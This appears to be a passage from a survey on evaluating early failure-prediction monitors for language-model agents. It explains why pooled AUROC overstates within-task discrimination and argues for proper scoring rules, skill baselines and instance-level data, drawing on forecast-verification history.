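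In the pooled column, the AUROC falls almost to chance within 16 tokens, although the sample of attempts stays the same. This is unexpected, because evidence about how an attempt is going should accumulate as the model writes. Bulut explains that the activations at first carry information about the question, which fades as the answer gets longer.

Bulut then looked for information that a probe trained across problems might miss. Subtracting each problem's average activation before training left the AUROC at chance after 4 tokens but raised it to 0.556 after 32 tokens. Separate probes for each problem did well on three of the 22 problems, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 after 4 tokens, but those three contain only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, the failed answers were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning first. Some failures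 are therefore detectable almost immediately, but they are not the common failures on hard problems.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found a stronger signal. Given one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, its probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of pairs. However, a simple classifier based on word frequencies did as well using the same 48 tokens of text. Correct answers also tended to state their conclusion later, so the probe may have picked up timing. The within-question test showed that there was a signal about the attempt, and the comparison with the text showed that this signal could be found without the model's activations.

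Many methods use a signal that takes less compute, the model's certainty about each next token. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measured this certainty in five models on three sets of maths and science questions. One measure, the *logit gap*, is how far the most probable token is ahead of the twentieth. Averaged over complete responses, it had an AUROC of 0.801 for pairs from different questions and 0.583 for pairs from the same question. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, close to the first figure, because 99.05% of pairs came from different questions.

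A developer who uses certainty to pick the best of several answers to one question should expect an AUROC closer to 0.58 than to 0.80. Even 0.58 would be optimistic for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, whose within-question AUROC was 0.529. Part of the difference between the across-question and within-question results comes from questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. When Zhou and colleagues excluded those questions, the difference for the logit gap shrank enough that it could have been due to chance.

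### Monitoring a coding agent

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues ran the equivalent test on agents, using public collections with repeated attempts:

- 80,036 runs by three Llama 3 models on 3,591 coding tasks
- 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B on 6,306 coding tasks
- 6,834 runs by 17 models on 134 tasks from ten domains
- two sets of 5,000 runs, in each of which one open model attempted 500 coding tasks ten times

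Each unit was one model on one task, so "within-task" comparisons also hold the model fixed. Only units with both a success and a failure can contribute to a within-task AUROC, and between 22% and 41% of units had both.

In more than 99.93% of failure–success pairs, the two runs came from different units. The team therefore built a *difficulty oracle*, which scores a run by how often the same model fails the same task, without using the run itself. The table compares the oracle with predictors that use the opening turns of each Llama run.

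| What the predictor uses | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Difficulty oracle, no turns | 0.945 | 0.500 |

Anyone choosing a monitor by its pooled AUROC would choose the oracle, which cannot tell a good run from a bad run of the same task. The oracle needs past results for that task, but predictors without them did similarly well. In the 17-model collection, a predictor based on the benchmark's difficulty labels and domains had a pooled AUROC of 0.826, which was 0.134 higher than a predictor that read the runs.

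Better monitors did not close the gap between pooled and within-task AUROC. The team tested EarlyEval, a published system for predicting failure early, on the Qwen3-Coder runs. Its pooled AUROC reached 0.72 before the agent had done anything, but its within-task AUROC after one step was between 0.49 and 0.52. Probes on the agents' activations averaged about 0.51 within tasks. A predictor that used only three measures of a run's length so far had a higher pooled AUROC than the best probe, but its within-task AUROC was 0.50.

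The team also rebuilt a monitor called Automata. The rebuilt version had a pooled AUROC of 0.806 on complete runs, close to the 0.799 reported in the original paper, so the reconstruction was faithful. After one turn, however, its within-task AUROC was 0.507. Automata's published checkpoints were also a problem because they fall at a percentage of the run's final length, which nobody knows while the agent is still working. At the 25% checkpoint, the monitor's AUROC was 0.630, compared with 0.566 at a fixed turn that revealed about as much of the run. Final length alone had an AUROC of 0.614.

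Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the within-task AUROC and λ next to the pooled figure. Most of their data come from programming, but they found similarly small λ values in four domains of tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

### A hard issue, a weak model or a bad run

Comparisons within a task can still mislead if different models made the attempts. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, studied 3,492 runs in which seven models each attempted 500 software issues once. A difficulty score based on the failures of 16 other models had a pooled AUROC of 0.92, against about 0.62 for predictors that read the runs. On pairs of runs from the same issue, these predictors still scored 0.60 to 0.61, so they appear to pick up a modest signal from the run itself.

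But a score based only on which model had made the attempt reached 0.72 on those pairs. Shi and Assunção separated the pairs in which the generally weaker model failed from the upsets, in which the stronger one failed. The predictors ordered 68% to 69% of the expected results correctly but only 42% of the upsets. A predictor that recognised failing runs would order more than half of each group correctly. These predictors had mostly learned to recognise the models, although they were not given the models' identities. Adding their scores to task difficulty and model identity changed the pooled AUROC by an amount statistically equivalent to zero in all 18 versions tested.

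Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, found the same problem in research on predicting task difficulty. Using results from 17 benchmarks, they forecast success from an agent's estimated ability minus a task's predicted difficulty. Giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUROC of 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUROC to 0.806, even though this method cannot rank tasks within a benchmark. Within benchmarks, their best predictor had a rank correlation of about 0.40 with measured difficulty, and 0.23 on benchmarks it had not seen in training.

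The variables an evaluator should hold fixed depend on the decision being made. A benchmark designer needs to order the tasks in the benchmark, but for someone monitoring a run, the task and model are already fixed. The right response to an alarm then depends on why the run is likely to fail. Shi and Assunção argue for stopping or asking a human if the issue is hard, switching to a stronger model if the current one is weak, and trying again if the run is bad.

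In repeated runs of two Llama models on 522 issues, issue difficulty accounted for an estimated 53% of the variation in outcomes and run-to-run variation for 42%, though some of that 42% may be chance that no monitor could foresee. Only 4.6% came from models being better at particular issues. Retrying could therefore repair many failures, but an alarm that responds to difficulty will flag the ones a retry is least likely to fix. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each issue in one half of the set and a 10% chance for each issue in the other half. Ninety percent of its failures will then be on the harder issues, where a retry works only 10% of the time.

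An experiment in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) fits this account. When a monitor raised an alarm, the researchers stopped the agent and restarted it from scratch, which raised the share of issues solved from 66.6% to only 66.8%. Offering the restarted agent the code edits from the interrupted run raised the share to 71.8%, so nearly all of the improvement came from keeping partial work.

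The usual evidence for switching models is also weaker than it looks. The best of Shi and Assunção's seven models solved 76.8% of issues, while 86.8% were solved by at least one of the seven. Luck could account for this apparent ten-point gain from picking the right model for each issue, since it produced gaps just as large in simulations where the models ranked the same on every issue. In the repeated runs, choosing a model for each issue based on past results for that issue gained 0.09 percentage points on new runs.

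### When stopping a run pays

To see what these AUROCs mean in practice, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget. At each step, a policy picks a task, and the replay draws one of that task's recorded runs at random and subtracts the tokens it used from the budget. If the run succeeded, the task leaves the pool. The policy's score is the number of different tasks solved before the tokens run out.

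Information about the tasks greatly increased the number solved. On one set of 500 tasks with a limit of 2 million tokens, taking the tasks in turn solved 53. Favouring tasks that needed few tokens and that another model had often solved raised this to 162, close to the 173 solved by a policy that used the true success rates. Every policy that considered token use was given each task's average in advance, so a real user would do somewhat worse.

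Stopping runs was much less useful than choosing tasks. On 250 held-out tasks, adding a monitor after the fifth turn to the task-choosing policy solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks, depending on the budget, but none of these differences was distinguishable from zero. Using the monitor without choosing tasks solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than choosing alone. This was despite a rule that favoured the monitor by counting against the budget only the tokens a stopped run had already used.

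The team then simulated monitors of different quality to find how accurate one must be before stopping runs helps. The required within-task AUROC was about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and about 0.93 with 5 million. The real early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. On the Qwen3-Coder runs, even a perfect monitor did not help at budgets from 2 to 10 million tokens. This is probably because a policy with a small budget already chooses tasks that are likely to be solved, which leaves few failing runs to stop.

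These thresholds apply to people who can choose their tasks. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, considered a user who would otherwise run every task to the end, and found that a much weaker monitor can pay for itself. Let g be the fraction of running costs that stopping avoids, m the cost of monitoring as a fraction of the same total, and r the share of successful runs that the monitor stops by mistake. The cost per solved task changes by the factor

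(1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

so stopping saves money whenever g is greater than m + r. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 software issues, a small monitor with an AUROC of about 0.62 lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5%. It stopped only 5% of the failing runs, but also only 1% of the successful ones. Claude Opus 5 had the highest AUROC in the study, 0.75, when it monitored Claude Sonnet 4.6. It avoided 16% of the running costs but its own fees came to 45% of them, so the cost per solved task rose by 35%.

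Liang and colleagues had one run per task for each agent, so λ is zero and their AUROCs don't measure how well the monitor can tell successful runs of a task from failed runs of the same task. This hardly matters to a user who wants to save money, because stopping work on a hopeless task saves money even if every other run of that task would fail too. For that user, the monitor should be compared with a cheaper method, such as skipping tasks that look hard before starting them. On the costlier SWE-bench Pro, the same monitor saved 24% with GPT-5.6 Luna but stopped 28% of the runs that would have succeeded, which a user who needs as many solutions as possible might not accept.

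Difficulty is useful in the same way when a model answers questions. Zhou and colleagues used certainty over the first 1,000 tokens to decide how many answers to generate for each question, and certainty near the end to weight the answers' votes. Compared with a simple majority vote over 256 answers, this reduced generated tokens by 82.4% and raised accuracy from 78.71% to 79.54%. Nearly all the saving came from the early certainty measure, which is a poor predictor of which answer is right.

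### Later signals and weaker agents

Within-task prediction improves as a run goes on. In the Llama models' runs of at least ten turns, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Wang and colleagues trained their monitor partly on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same issue, and it raises no alarms in the first 20 steps. With a target of stopping 5% of successful runs, it saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens across four agents. For the agent with the 20.4% saving, a rule based only on step count saved 11.4%, so the text of the run added useful information beyond its length.

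Failures are also easier to recognise in weaker agents. Across the 17 models in Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' data, capability and within-task AUROC had a rank correlation of −0.66. The AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. The models differ in other ways, so capability may not be the cause, but results from weak models are a poor guide to how well a monitor will work on a strong one.

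One of the most impressive positive results may partly reflect differences in difficulty between tasks. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters that played a crafting game or shopped on a simulated website. In the best case, the probe had an AUROC of 0.86 after one round, and stopping runs it predicted would fail saved 60.2% of tokens with a target of keeping 90% of the successes. They put all runs of a task in either the training data or the test data, so the probe could not memorise tasks. However, it could still learn what hard tasks have in common, and the AUROC pools runs of different tasks. With four or eight attempts at every task, comparing runs of the same task would show how well the probe distinguishes successes from failures when the task is held fixed.

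None of the near-chance results proves that early runs contain no information. In Bulut's test on new problems, early signals raised the AUROC by 0.026 over a baseline that used only the question and the model. The 95% interval, from −0.054 to 0.167, is compatible with no effect and with a fairly large one. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' probe test on one of the 500-task sets was more precise. With 142 tasks that had both outcomes, it could rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or more, but not one of 0.53. Detecting an AUROC of 0.53 would take roughly three times as many such tasks.

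## The case for scoring forecasts instead of correlating them

A monitor with a high within-task AUROC usually ranks a task's successful runs above its failed ones. An engineer deciding whether to stop a run also needs to know whether its chance of success is 5% or 50%, because that determines whether the remaining tokens are worth buying. Neither an AUROC nor a correlation, at any level of aggregation, shows whether the monitor gets that probability right. People who raise this objection want evaluators to treat predictions as probability forecasts and score them the way meteorologists score rain forecasts.

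### Right order, wrong probabilities

Suppose a language model answers equal numbers of three kinds of question and gets 30%, 60% and 90% of them wrong. A forecaster puts the chance of an error at 1%, 2% and 3%, respectively. Each error rate is 30 times the forecast, so the correlation across the three kinds is 1. If a company used these forecasts and had a person check every answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong, it would check nothing, although 60% of the answers are wrong. Every correlation and AUROC would be the same if the forecaster hadstated the true rates instead.

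Real models make a milder version of this mistake. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) gave language models rows of data about people and other subjects from 31 datasets and asked for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The median AUROC was 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.71 for a small Llama model, so both tended to give higher probabilities to cases where the outcome occurred. The team also checked whether the probabilities matched actual rates, using *expected calibration error* (ECE). ECE groups forecasts into bins and averages the gaps between each bin's average forecast and its actual share of events, giving larger bins more weight. The median ECE was 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.17 for Llama. On many datasets, a model's probabilities were too high or too low across the whole range, which suggests that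 it misjudged how common the outcome was.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that calibration should become a primary target in evaluating and training language models, and that every standard benchmark report should include calibration metrics. They consider this most urgent for agents, because one badly calibrated decision can affect the rest of a task.

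### What makes a scoring rule proper

Weather forecasters have long known that a badly chosen score can tempt them to misreport what they believe. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score meant to remove the temptation. Let p be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)² over all forecasts, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's original version also counted the probability of the event not happening, which doubles every value.)

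Suppose the true probability is q. The expected penalty for stating p is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot control q(1 − q), which comes from the randomness of the event. The other term is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so an honest forecast has the lowest expected penalty. A scoring rule with this property is *proper*, and it is *strictly proper* if every other forecast does worse.

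The *log score* is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Its expected value is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which has derivative (p − q) / (p(1 − p)) with respect to p. The derivative is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the expected score is again lowest at p = q.

Plausible alternatives can fail this test. If an evaluator used the distance between p and y instead of its square, a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, find the same fault in the linear score for continuous quantities. The share of forecasts on the right side of 50% is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% expects the same score for reporting 51%, 70% or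 99%.

Gneiting and Raftery's standard 2007 article, first issued as a report, proves which scoring rules are proper in general. For a yes-or-no event with probability q, an honest forecaster's expected Brier penalty is q(1 − q), which plotted against q is a curve that bends downwards. The expected penalty of someone who always states p is a straight line, tangent to that curve at q = p. A curve that bends downwards lies below all its tangents, so a dishonest forecast can never have a lower expected penalty than an honest one. Any other curve that bends downwards gives another proper rule.

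The choice of scoring rule depends on whose decisions the forecasts serve. Each user might take a precaution when the forecast exceeds their own threshold c, losing 1 − c if the event happens and they haven't prepared, and c if they prepare and it doesn't happen. The Brier score is twice the average loss over users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The log score gives far more weight to users with thresholds near 0 or 1, such as an operator who would shut down a system over a 0.1% risk of disaster. If a forecaster says 99.9% instead of 99% and the event doesn't happen, the Brier penalty rises from 0.980 to 0.998, while the log penalty rises from 4.6 to 6.9.

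Both scores expose the forecaster who put the chance of an error at 1%, 2% and 3%:

| Stated chance of an error | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2% and 3% | 0.572 | 2.30 |
| 50% every time | 0.250 | 0.69 |
| 60% every time | 0.240 | 0.67 |
| 30%, 60% and 90% | 0.180 | 0.54 |

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A single number doesn't explain why a forecast did badly. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Group the forecasts by the probability stated. Let n_k be the number of forecasts that stated P_k, f_k the share of those cases in which the event happened, f the share over all N cases, and Σ the sum over the groups:

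Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − P_k)²

resolution = Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − f)²

uncertainty = f(1 − f)

Reliability is an error that measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies, so a calibrated forecaster has a reliability of 0. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate cases where the event is common from cases where it is rare, and a larger value lowers the total. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes.

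In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert shows that the same parts can be found by subtracting Brier scores. Reliability is how much the score falls when each stated probability is replaced with how often the event occurred when that probability was stated. Resolution is how much lower the resulting score is than the score of a forecaster who always states f.

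For the forecasts of 1%, 2% and 3%, reliability is 0.392, resolution is 0.060 and uncertainty is 0.240, so the score in the table is 0.392 − 0.060 + 0.240 = 0.572. Forecasting the true rates instead would reduce the reliability term to 0 and leave resolution unchanged.

The split also shows what a correlation measures. Once forecasts are calibrated, their squared correlation with the outcomes equals resolution divided by uncertainty. Here that is 0.060 / 0.240 = 0.25, so the pooled correlation is 0.5, both before and after the correction. One argument for correlations is that they measure the part that is hard to fix. Anyone with a set of known outcomes can multiply the forecasts by 30, but no adjustment of the scale can separate cases that received the same forecast. This is a good reason to report a correlation when a user will recalibrate the forecasts anyway, but it doesn't help the company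 that uses the probabilities as they are.

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) applied Murphy's split to language models' ratings of their own answers. Twelve models answered questions from 38 tasks, then rated their confidence, the effort the question required, and their ability, among other things. Predictions from the effort ratings were consistently less over-optimistic than those from confidence, and effort and ability usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did. The main comparison pools many tasks, so part of this advantage may come from the models recognising which tasks are hard.

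### Finley's tornadoes

A score also needs a baseline. In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast whether tornadoes would occur in each of 18 districts. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were correct. G. K. Gilbert replied within two months that always forecasting no tornado would have been correct 98.2% of the time (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*).

The counts, which CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* sets out, show how both figures can be true:

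| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's forecasts were informative. A tornado followed 28% of his warnings but only 0.9% of his forecasts of no tornado. Gilbert devised a measure that subtracts the hits expected by chance, which were 1.8 in Finley's case. Finley scored 0.216 on it, where 1 is perfect. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornado cases with a warning and subtracted the share of tornado-free cases with a warning, which gave 0.523. Always forecasting no tornado scores 0 on both measures.

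The modern equivalent for probabilities is a *skill score*, which compares a forecaster's Brier score with that of a baseline:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline, and a negative value is worse. The usual baseline is to forecast the overall base rate every time. Finley's base rate was 1.8%, so the baseline's Brier score is 0.0179. Reading his warnings as 100% and his all-clears as 0% gives him a score of 0.0339 and a skill of −0.90. If he had instead stated 28% and 0.9%, his score would have been 0.0153 and his skill 0.14. His forecasts had some resolution, but stating them with certainty worsened his score by more than the resolution improved it.

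Skill scores have a theoretical flaw. Gneiting and Raftery point out that dividing by a baseline's score generally makes a proper scoring rule improper, so a forecaster may gain slightly by misreporting their beliefs. Murphy showed that, for the Brier score, this gain becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

Researchers who test language models face Gilbert's problem again because the baseline changes with the difficulty of the questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses questions with four options, so a model that guesses at random and reports 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. On evenly balanced yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses at random and reports 50% confidence would score 0.25.

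A model's own accuracy affects its Brier score in the same way. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, and neither model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, but their Brier scores are 0.0475 and 0.24. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) found that more accurate models tended to have better calibration scores across several model families (the correlation was −0.67, where lower scores are better). Ranking models by raw Brier score therefore partly ranks them by accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which tests models on questions from a prediction market, also reports skill relative to always stating the base rate.

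### Calibrated on average

ECE has a worse problem than the Brier score. A model that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer gets an ECE of 0, because all its forecasts fall in one bin, where the average forecast matches the average outcome. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) raises this objection, as does *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), which studies models that grade steps of reasoning.

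In the earlier example of an agent that succeeds at three tasks 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, a forecaster could predict 50% for all thirty runs. The forecasts are 40 points too low on the first task and 40 points too high on the third, but these errors cancel and the ECE is 0. They do raise the Brier score, which is 0.25, compared with 0.143 for a forecaster who predicts each task's own success rate.

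*Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that errors in forecasts of people's choices nearly cancelled out. The data came from an earlier experiment in which 42 students played a repeated game with five AI agents, each prompted to show a different personality trait. In each round, the student and the agent could talk before choosing whether to cooperate or defect. Both gained if both cooperated, but a student could gain more by defecting against an agent that cooperated. Eight language models predicted the students' choices from the earlier decisions and the conversation.

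Averaged over all agents, the models' predicted cooperation rate was only 0.1 percentage points below the actual rate. But they predicted that students would cooperate with the extraverted agent in 63.1% of rounds, 8.6 points above the actual 54.5%, and with the agreeable agent in 64.5%, 6.0 points below the actual 70.6%. With only 42 students, neither bias was distinguishable from zero after correction for multiple tests, but the 14.6-point difference between them was. A company that used these forecasts with a single persona could therefore be relying on biased predictions, even though the overall average was accurate.

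The AUROC did not reveal the bias either. It was between 0.76 and 0.82 for every agent, with no significant differences, because the models ranked the decisions about equally well in each group even though they did not predict the change in level. A proper score would include the bias, since squared errors cannot cancel, but the effect would be small. An average error of 8.6 points adds at least 0.086², or 0.007, to the Brier score for the extraverted agent, where the uncertainty term is about 0.25. Checking calibration separately for each persona shows the bias much more clearly than looking for such a small change in the total score.

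Overall accuracy hid another pair of opposing changes in the 646 rounds where students said beforehand what they would do. Showing the models that round's conversation as well as the game's earlier decisions raised accuracy in these rounds only from 73% to 74%. Accuracy rose from 76% to 95% in the 470 rounds where students kept their word, but fell from 65% to 17% in the 176 where they broke it.

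This split exaggerates the fault, because nobody knows in advance which promises people will keep. Even an ideal forecaster should raise the predicted chance of cooperation after a sincere-sounding promise, and will then do better when the player keeps it and worse when the player breaks it. A fair test groups the rounds by something the forecaster could have known. Zhang and colleagues did this for the 53 rounds in which students announced a choice they had not yet made in that game. The models predicted a 13% chance that students would keep their word when they did not see the conversation, and a 69% chance when they did. The actual rate was 40%, so seeing the conversation changed the models' error from 27 points too low to 29 points too high.

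The researchers then gave the models a record of what each student had promised in earlier rounds and what they had done next. The average forecast for those 53 rounds fell to 40%, the same as the observed rate. The 95% interval around that rate is 25% to 58%, so the exact match is partly luck, but the improvement is large.

### A baseline that knows the task

Replacing correlations with a proper score does not by itself show whether a predictor can distinguish a task's successful runs from its failed ones. In the same three-task example, the predictor whose average scores matched the success rates, but which ranked the runs of each task in reverse, has a Brier score of 0.173, better than the 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50%. The table compares its score with those of forecasts that use each task's success rate and of the predictor that ranked the runs correctly.

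| Forecasts for the thirty runs | Brier score | Skill against 50% | Skill against the task's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every run | 0.250 | 0.00 | −0.74 |
| Runs in reverse order | 0.173 | 0.31 | −0.21 |
| Each task's own rate | 0.143 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Runs in correct order | 0.116 | 0.54 | 0.19 |

The reversed predictor has a respectable skill of 0.31 against the constant baseline. Its information about individual runs makes its forecasts worse, but this shows up only against the baseline that uses each task's success rate.

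Murphy's split can miss the reversal too. With the forecasts in three wide bins, one for each task, reliability is 0, resolution is 0.107 and uncertainty is 0.25. These combine to give 0.143, the score a predictor would get by always forecasting each task's event rate. The actual predictor's score is 0.173, and the missing 0.030 contains the entire penalty for the reversed order. Siegert explains that such a gap can arise whenever forecasts vary within a bin, because the split then describes the bin averages instead of the forecasts. Narrower bins reduce the gap but contain fewer cases. If every forecast has its own bin, each bin's event rate is 0 or 1 and resolution looks perfect for any predictor.

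Meteorologists had the same problem when they pooled places with different climates. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine two islands where forecasters can do no better than state how often an event happens on each island. Suppose the temperature exceeds zero on 84% of days on one island and 16% on the other, and forecasters state those rates every day. Their Brier score is 0.134. Always forecasting the pooled base rate of 50% scores 0.25, so their skill appears to be 0.46. Their skill is 0 when calculated separately for each island. Hamill and Juras, in *Overestimating Forecast Skill Through Improper Application of Verification Metrics*, call this an example of Simpson's paradox.

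The effect was also large in real forecasts. Hamill and Juras took 25 winters of rain forecasts for the mainland United States and calculated Gilbert's 1884 measure, now called the equitable threat score. With all locations in one table, the score was 0.415. When they divided the locations into six groups by how often heavy rain fell and averaged the groups' scores, the result was about 0.28. The forecasts still had skill, but about a third of the original score came from mixing wet places with dry ones.

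They recommend calculating skill separately for places with similar climates or redefining the event so that it is equally common everywhere. For instance, a forecaster can ask whether the temperature will exceed the local median instead of whether it will exceed zero. They also advise running a forecast with no skill through the whole calculation to confirm that it scores 0. In an AI evaluation, this check would use each task's success rate as the forecast for all of its runs.

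This baseline is hard to construct. With ten runs per task, the observed success rate is calculated from the same runs it is scored on, so its expected Brier score is 10% lower than that of the true rate. A forecaster who knew every true rate would therefore appear to have a skill of about −0.11. Predicting each run from the other nine avoids this problem but adds noise to the baseline, and the same forecaster then appears to have a skill of about 0.10. With only one run per task, the evaluator needs results from earlier runs to estimate a separate rate.

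Evaluators also have to choose how to weight tasks. In a pooled Brier score, a task with a 50% success rate contributes an uncertainty of 0.25 and a task with a 90% rate contributes only 0.09, so the first task has almost three times as much influence on the skill score. Hamill and Juras suggest calculating the skill of each group separately and averaging the results. This treats tasks more equally, but a task's skill score can be very noisy if it has few failures and is undefined if it has none.

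### Scoring a forecast that changes during a run

An agent's chance of success can change with every step. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) propose scoring the whole sequence of forecasts. The target at each step is the probability that the agent will eventually succeed, given everything that has happened so far in the run. They point out that AUROC and a version of ECE for whole runs don't strictly elicit these probabilities, so a forecaster can do well on either metric without reporting them.

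As an alternative, Raghu and colleagues propose the *Trajectory Proper Score*, which applies a proper score across the steps of a run, weighted by a chosen schedule. They prove that when every run has a known outcome, a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability at every step. The weights determine whether a mistake at step 2 counts for more than one at step 20. Some runs end before anyone knows whether they would have succeeded, for example because a budget ran out. For these, they derive a score that uses only the observed steps, and an approximation for when the exact score requires a quantity that nobody has estimated.

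A score of this kind still needs a baseline that accounts for the task's difficulty. In the two Django tasks from the discussion of agent monitors, an agent solved one nine times out of ten and the other once out of ten. A forecaster who states 90% for the first and 10% for the second at every step has a Brier score of 0.09, which is a skill of 0.64 against a constant 50% forecast, without reacting to anything the agent does. Comparing each step's score with that of the forecast made before the run began gives an improvement of zero.

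## Can agreement on single cases be worked out from totals?

To validate a predictor on single cases, an evaluator needs a record of each case, but many evaluations publish only totals. A developer may report that a monitor flagged 10% of an agent's runs and that 10% of the runs failed, without saying whether they were the same runs. If readers could calculate the overlap from those two figures, evaluators would have much less reason to collect instance-level data. Social scientists call the problem of inferring individual behavior from group totals *ecological inference*. They have worked on it for decades because ballots are secret and election officials publish only precinct totals.

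### What the totals rule out

Suppose a monitor flags 10 of 100 runs as likely to fail, and 10 runs do fail. The totals match, but the monitor may have flagged all of the failed runs, none of them, or any number in between. If it instead flags 70 runs and 60 fail, at least 30 of the flagged runs must have failed, because only 40 runs succeeded. The number of hits (flagged runs that failed) is therefore between 30 and 60.

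In general, let a be the share of runs flagged, b the share that failed, and h the share that were both. The hits cannot exceed either total. The share of runs that were flagged, failed or both is a + b − h, which cannot exceed 1, so h must be at least a + b − 1. Together these limits give

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ h ≤ min(a, b)

Duncan and Davis published these bounds in 1953. They require no assumptions beyond correct totals, but they are often too wide to be useful:

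| Flagged, of 100 | Failed, of 100 | Possible hits | Hits expected from random flags | Possible accuracy | Possible correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 to 10 | 1 | 80% to 100% | −0.11 to 1.00 |
| 70 | 60 | 30 to 60 | 42 | 30% to 90% | −0.53 to 0.80 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 to 50 | 25 | 0% to 100% | −1.00 to 1.00 |

In the top row, a monitor that misses every failure still classifies 80% of runs correctly. The width of the interval for h is the smallest of a, b, 1 − a and 1 − b, so the totals are most informative when nearly all runs have the same outcome or the same flag. When both totals are 50%, any level of agreement is possible, from 0% to 100%. Huang extends the bounds to quantities that can take any value from 0 to 1, such as predicted probabilities.

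Separate totals for each task can narrow the bounds. Suppose the 100 runs with 70 flags and 60 failures come from two tasks with 50 runs each. On the harder task, the monitor flagged all 50 runs and 45 failed, so there were exactly 45 hits. On the easier task, it flagged 20 runs and 15 failed, which allows 0 to 15 hits. The total is therefore between 45 and 60 hits. But the 45 hits on the harder task don't show that the monitor can tell a bad run from a good one, because it flagged every run. The totals for the easier task don't show this either, because the monitor could have caught any number of the 15 failures.

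### Fitting a line through the totals

Gary King's *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (1997) describes a court case that depended on such totals. In 1994, federal judges in Ohio needed to know whether Black and white residents voted differently. In one district, 55,054 of the 80,760 people of voting age were Black, and the Democratic candidate had received 19,896 votes. From these totals alone, Black voters could have cast all of those votes or none of them.

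To get a single estimate, the expert witness used a version of *ecological regression*, a method Goodman described in 1953. Applied to a monitor, it works as follows. For each task, let x be the share of runs flagged, F the failure rate among flagged runs, G the failure rate among unflagged runs, and Y the overall failure rate. Then

Y = F × x + G × (1 − x) = G + (F − G) × x

This is exactly true for every task, but the totals give only Y and x, so F and G remain unknown. The method assumes that F and G do not vary systematically with x. If so, the tasks should lie around a straight line on a plot of Y against x. The height of the line at x = 0 estimates G, and its height at x = 1 estimates F.

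For example, suppose a monitor flags 20% of runs on one task, where 26% of all runs fail, and 60% on another, where 58% fail. If we plot failure rate against flag rate, the line through these two points has a slope of 0.8. It gives a failure rate of 10% when no runs are flagged and 90% when all are, so the monitor looks excellent. But the same totals could come from a monitor that flags runs at random within each task and flags more of them on harder tasks. Flagged and unflagged runs would then fail at the same rate within each task, 26% on the first and 58% on the second. With equal numbers of runs per task, only half of all flagged runs would fail, rather than 90%.

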